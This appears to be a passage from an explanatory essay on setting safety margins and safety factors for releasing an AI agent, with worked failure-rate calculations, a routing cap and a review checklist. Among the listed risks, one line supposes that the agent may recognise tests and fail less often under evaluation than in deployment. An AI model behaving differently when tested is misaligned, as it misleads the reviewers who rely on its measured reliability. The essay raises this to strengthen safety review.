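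This is a good argument for having some protection beyond what the calculation supports, but it doesn't show how much. A ship with lifeboats for half its passengers also has protection against an error in the analysis. If nobody can estimate a danger, nobody can show that a factor of 5 covers it. *Risk Analysis in Civil Engineering* warns that high safety factors, combined with little information about how structures really behave, can lead people to believe in absolute safety.

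A customary safety factor can also be less cautious than the data warrant. In *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules*, Clausen and Cantwell (2007) invent an example in which 4 mg/kg of body weight of a substance causes no observable harm in rats. Dividing by the usual factor of 10 gives a supposedly safe dose of 0.4 mg/kg for people. But the data in the example are also consistent with a safe dose for rats as low as 2 mg/kg and with people being up to 13 times as sensitive as rats. Using both of these cautious values gives a safe dose of about 0.15 mg/kg for people, less than half of what the customary factor permits.

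Doorn and Hansson's *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?* (2011) concludes that the two approaches complement each other. Probabilities are useful for setting priorities and for judging how much a safety measure helps, while safety factors are indispensable for dangers that have no meaningful probability. For the agent, this suggests that the developer should calculate the effect of a change in the mix, which she can do well, and keep a separate allowance for what she can't calculate.

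### Adding a factor without counting twice

*Safety Factors and Probability in Structural Design* (1969) combines an allowable risk with an "uncertainty factor" for incomplete information and imperfect knowledge. Vrouwenvelder (2014), in *Reliability based structural design*, says that a Bayesian calculation should in principle account for every uncertainty, but that engineers in practice still use other safety concepts alongside it.

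An added factor has to cover something the calculation omits. Suppose similar agents have failed up to five times as often in use as in tests, with a factor of 2.5 due to the changed mix of tasks and the remaining factor of 2 due to changes in the agents' tools. Multiplying the agent's measured failure rate by 5 gives 0.99%, just within its limit.

Suppose the developer first calculates that a rise in unusual tasks to 8% raises the failure rate from 0.198% to 0.49%, a factor of about 2.5. If she then multiplies by 5 to be safe, she gets 2.5% and rejects the agent, but she has counted the change in the mix twice. She should multiply only by 2, for the tools, which gives 0.98%.

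Multiplying factors can produce a larger margin than intended, even when the factors cover different uncertainties. Toxicologists often divide a dose by 10 for the difference between animals and people, and by another 10 for unusually sensitive people. Suppose each factor is large enough in 95% of cases, and the two uncertainties are independent and follow normal curves on a logarithmic scale. The combined factor of 100 is then large enough in 99% of cases, although a factor of 26 would be enough in 95%. A toxicologist may well want the extra protection, but should choose it deliberately.

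Double counting makes a margin larger, which can keep a useful system off the market and hide a gap elsewhere. A developer who sees a combined factor of 12 may stop asking whether any of it covers new kinds of task.

### A margin statement for the agent

The earlier calculations used different facts for each method, so their results are hard to compare. Suppose instead that the developer always knows that at least 2% of tasks will be unusual and is 90% sure that at most 8% will be. The agent's failure rate on each kind of task stays the same, except in the row on past customers, whose records include every kind of change.

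| Representation of the shift | Result | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking shift | The agent reaches its limit when 18.4% of tasks are unusual | None about how likely this is |
| Information projection | Failure rate of 0.198% | Deployment has the mix closest to testing that fits the facts |
| Maximum-entropy prior | 8.9% chance of exceeding the limit | Shares from 2% to 8% are equally likely, and so are shares from 8% to 100% |
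| Worst case over a set | Failure rate of at most 0.49% | The share never exceeds 8% |
| Prior learned from 19 past customers, whose failure rates were at most 4 times the measured rate | At least a 95% chance that the failure rate is at most 0.79% | The next customer is like another draw from the same group |
| Partly specified prior | 0% to 10% chance of exceeding the limit | Only the developer's two statements |

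A developer who accepts a 5% risk of exceeding the limit could release the agent if she relied on the worst case or the past customers, but not if she relied on the maximum-entropy prior. The results differ mainly because of how the methods treat the remaining 10% of the probability. The worst-case calculation leaves out shares above 8%. The maximum-entropy prior spreads the 10% evenly up to a share of 100%. If she spread it only up to 30%, the chance of exceeding the limit would fall from 8.9% to 5.3%. She knows nothing that favours one treatment over the other.

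She can avoid relying on any of them by controlling the share. Suppose the deployer installs a router, a program that passes unusual tasks to people whenever they would make up more than 6% of the tasks the agent attempts. A cap of 8% would be too high, because the agent would fail on 0.98% of tasks if its failure rates also doubled. With a cap of 6%, the statement might contain these figures:

| Step | Failure rate | Source |
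|---|---|---|
| Result in testing, with 2% unusual tasks | 0.198% | Measured, and treated as exact |
| Unusual tasks rise to 6% | 0.394% | Enforced by the router |
| All failure rates also double | 0.788% | Judgement of the engineers, who are 90% sure that the increase won't be larger |
| Limit | 1% | Set by the company before testing |

The remaining 0.212 percentage points have to cover everything else, including new kinds of task and sampling error. If the agent fails on every new kind of task, about one task in 470 can be new before the margin is used up. That leaves nothing for sampling error. If the 5% failure rate came from ten failures in 200 unusual tasks, its 95% upper bound is about 8.3%, which raises the total to 1.18%, and the agent fails the review. If it came from 50 failures in 1,000 unusual tasks, the bound is about 6.3% and the total is 0.94%. The agent then passes, but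 only about one task in 1,800 can be new.

The developer should therefore run the 1,000 tests before release, and the statement should say what could still make it wrong:

- *The router may miss unusual tasks.* If it overlooks one in five and 30% of incoming tasks are unusual, about 13% of the tasks the agent attempts will be unusual despite the cap. With doubled failure rates, the agent would fail on 1.5% of them.
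- *The agent may recognise tests.* If it really fails on 20% of unusual tasks, its failure rate at the cap is 1.3%, even if nothing else changes.
- *Users may look for weaknesses.* An attacker can choose ordinary-looking tasks on which the agent fails, which neither the cap nor the doubling covers.

The developer should also explain in the statement when she will withdraw it. She might do so if checks in deployment show that the agent fails on more than 10% of unusual tasks, double the measured rate, or if more than one task in 1,800 is of a new kind. A change to the agent or its tools should trigger a new review.

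She can then claim only that the agent will fail on no more than 1% of tasks if the engineers' judgement is right, the router works and the listed problems don't occur. The engineers' 90% applies only to their claim about the failure rates, so she shouldn't present it as the probability that the agent is safe.

### Signs of an unsound margin

A reviewer should be especially suspicious of a radius that the developer chose after seeing the result. If only the mix can change, the agent stays within its limit up to a relative entropy of 0.258 nats. A developer who knows this could call 0.25 nats a generous allowance and report that the agent passes, although it would fail at 0.3 nats. She may report 0.258 nats as the breaking shift, but she needs separate evidence for how large a shift is likely. A dated record of her choice, like the forecasts that OpenAI's researchers registered in advance,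 would show that she made it before knowing the result.

It is also a bad sign if the verdict depends on a technical choice that the statement doesn't defend, such as the scale on which a prior is uniform. The reviewer can test this by changing one assumption at a time.

The allowance for shift shouldn't shrink just because the developer ran more tests from the reference distribution. If it does, she has probably used a radius that covers only sampling error. An expected failure rate is also the wrong measure when the limit applies to each customer separately, because it averages across customers and can be within the limit even when some of them are far beyond it.

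Clausen and Cantwell point out that people have adjusted some safety factors over many years, and that the detailed reasons are sometimes lost. Such a factor may still be a good one, but a reviewer can't tell whether those reasons apply to a new system. If nobody knows which uncertainty the factor covers, the reviewer also can't tell whether the rest of the calculation already accounts for that uncertainty.

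A margin can disappear through a series of changes that are each acceptable. The NEA (2007), the OECD's nuclear agency, reports that some experts worry that changes to nuclear plants, such as higher power or longer operating lives, can erode the original safety margins even though the plants still meet every regulatory requirement. The combined effect of several changes can also be larger than the sum of their separate effects.

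The same could happen to the agent. Suppose a company compares each update only with the version before it, and approves any update that raises failure rates by no more than 20%. It would approve five updates in a row that each raised them by 20%. The agent would then fail on 0.49% of the original test mix, still less than half its limit, but its breaking share would have fallen from 18.4% to 6.2%, only 0.2 percentage points above the 6% cap.
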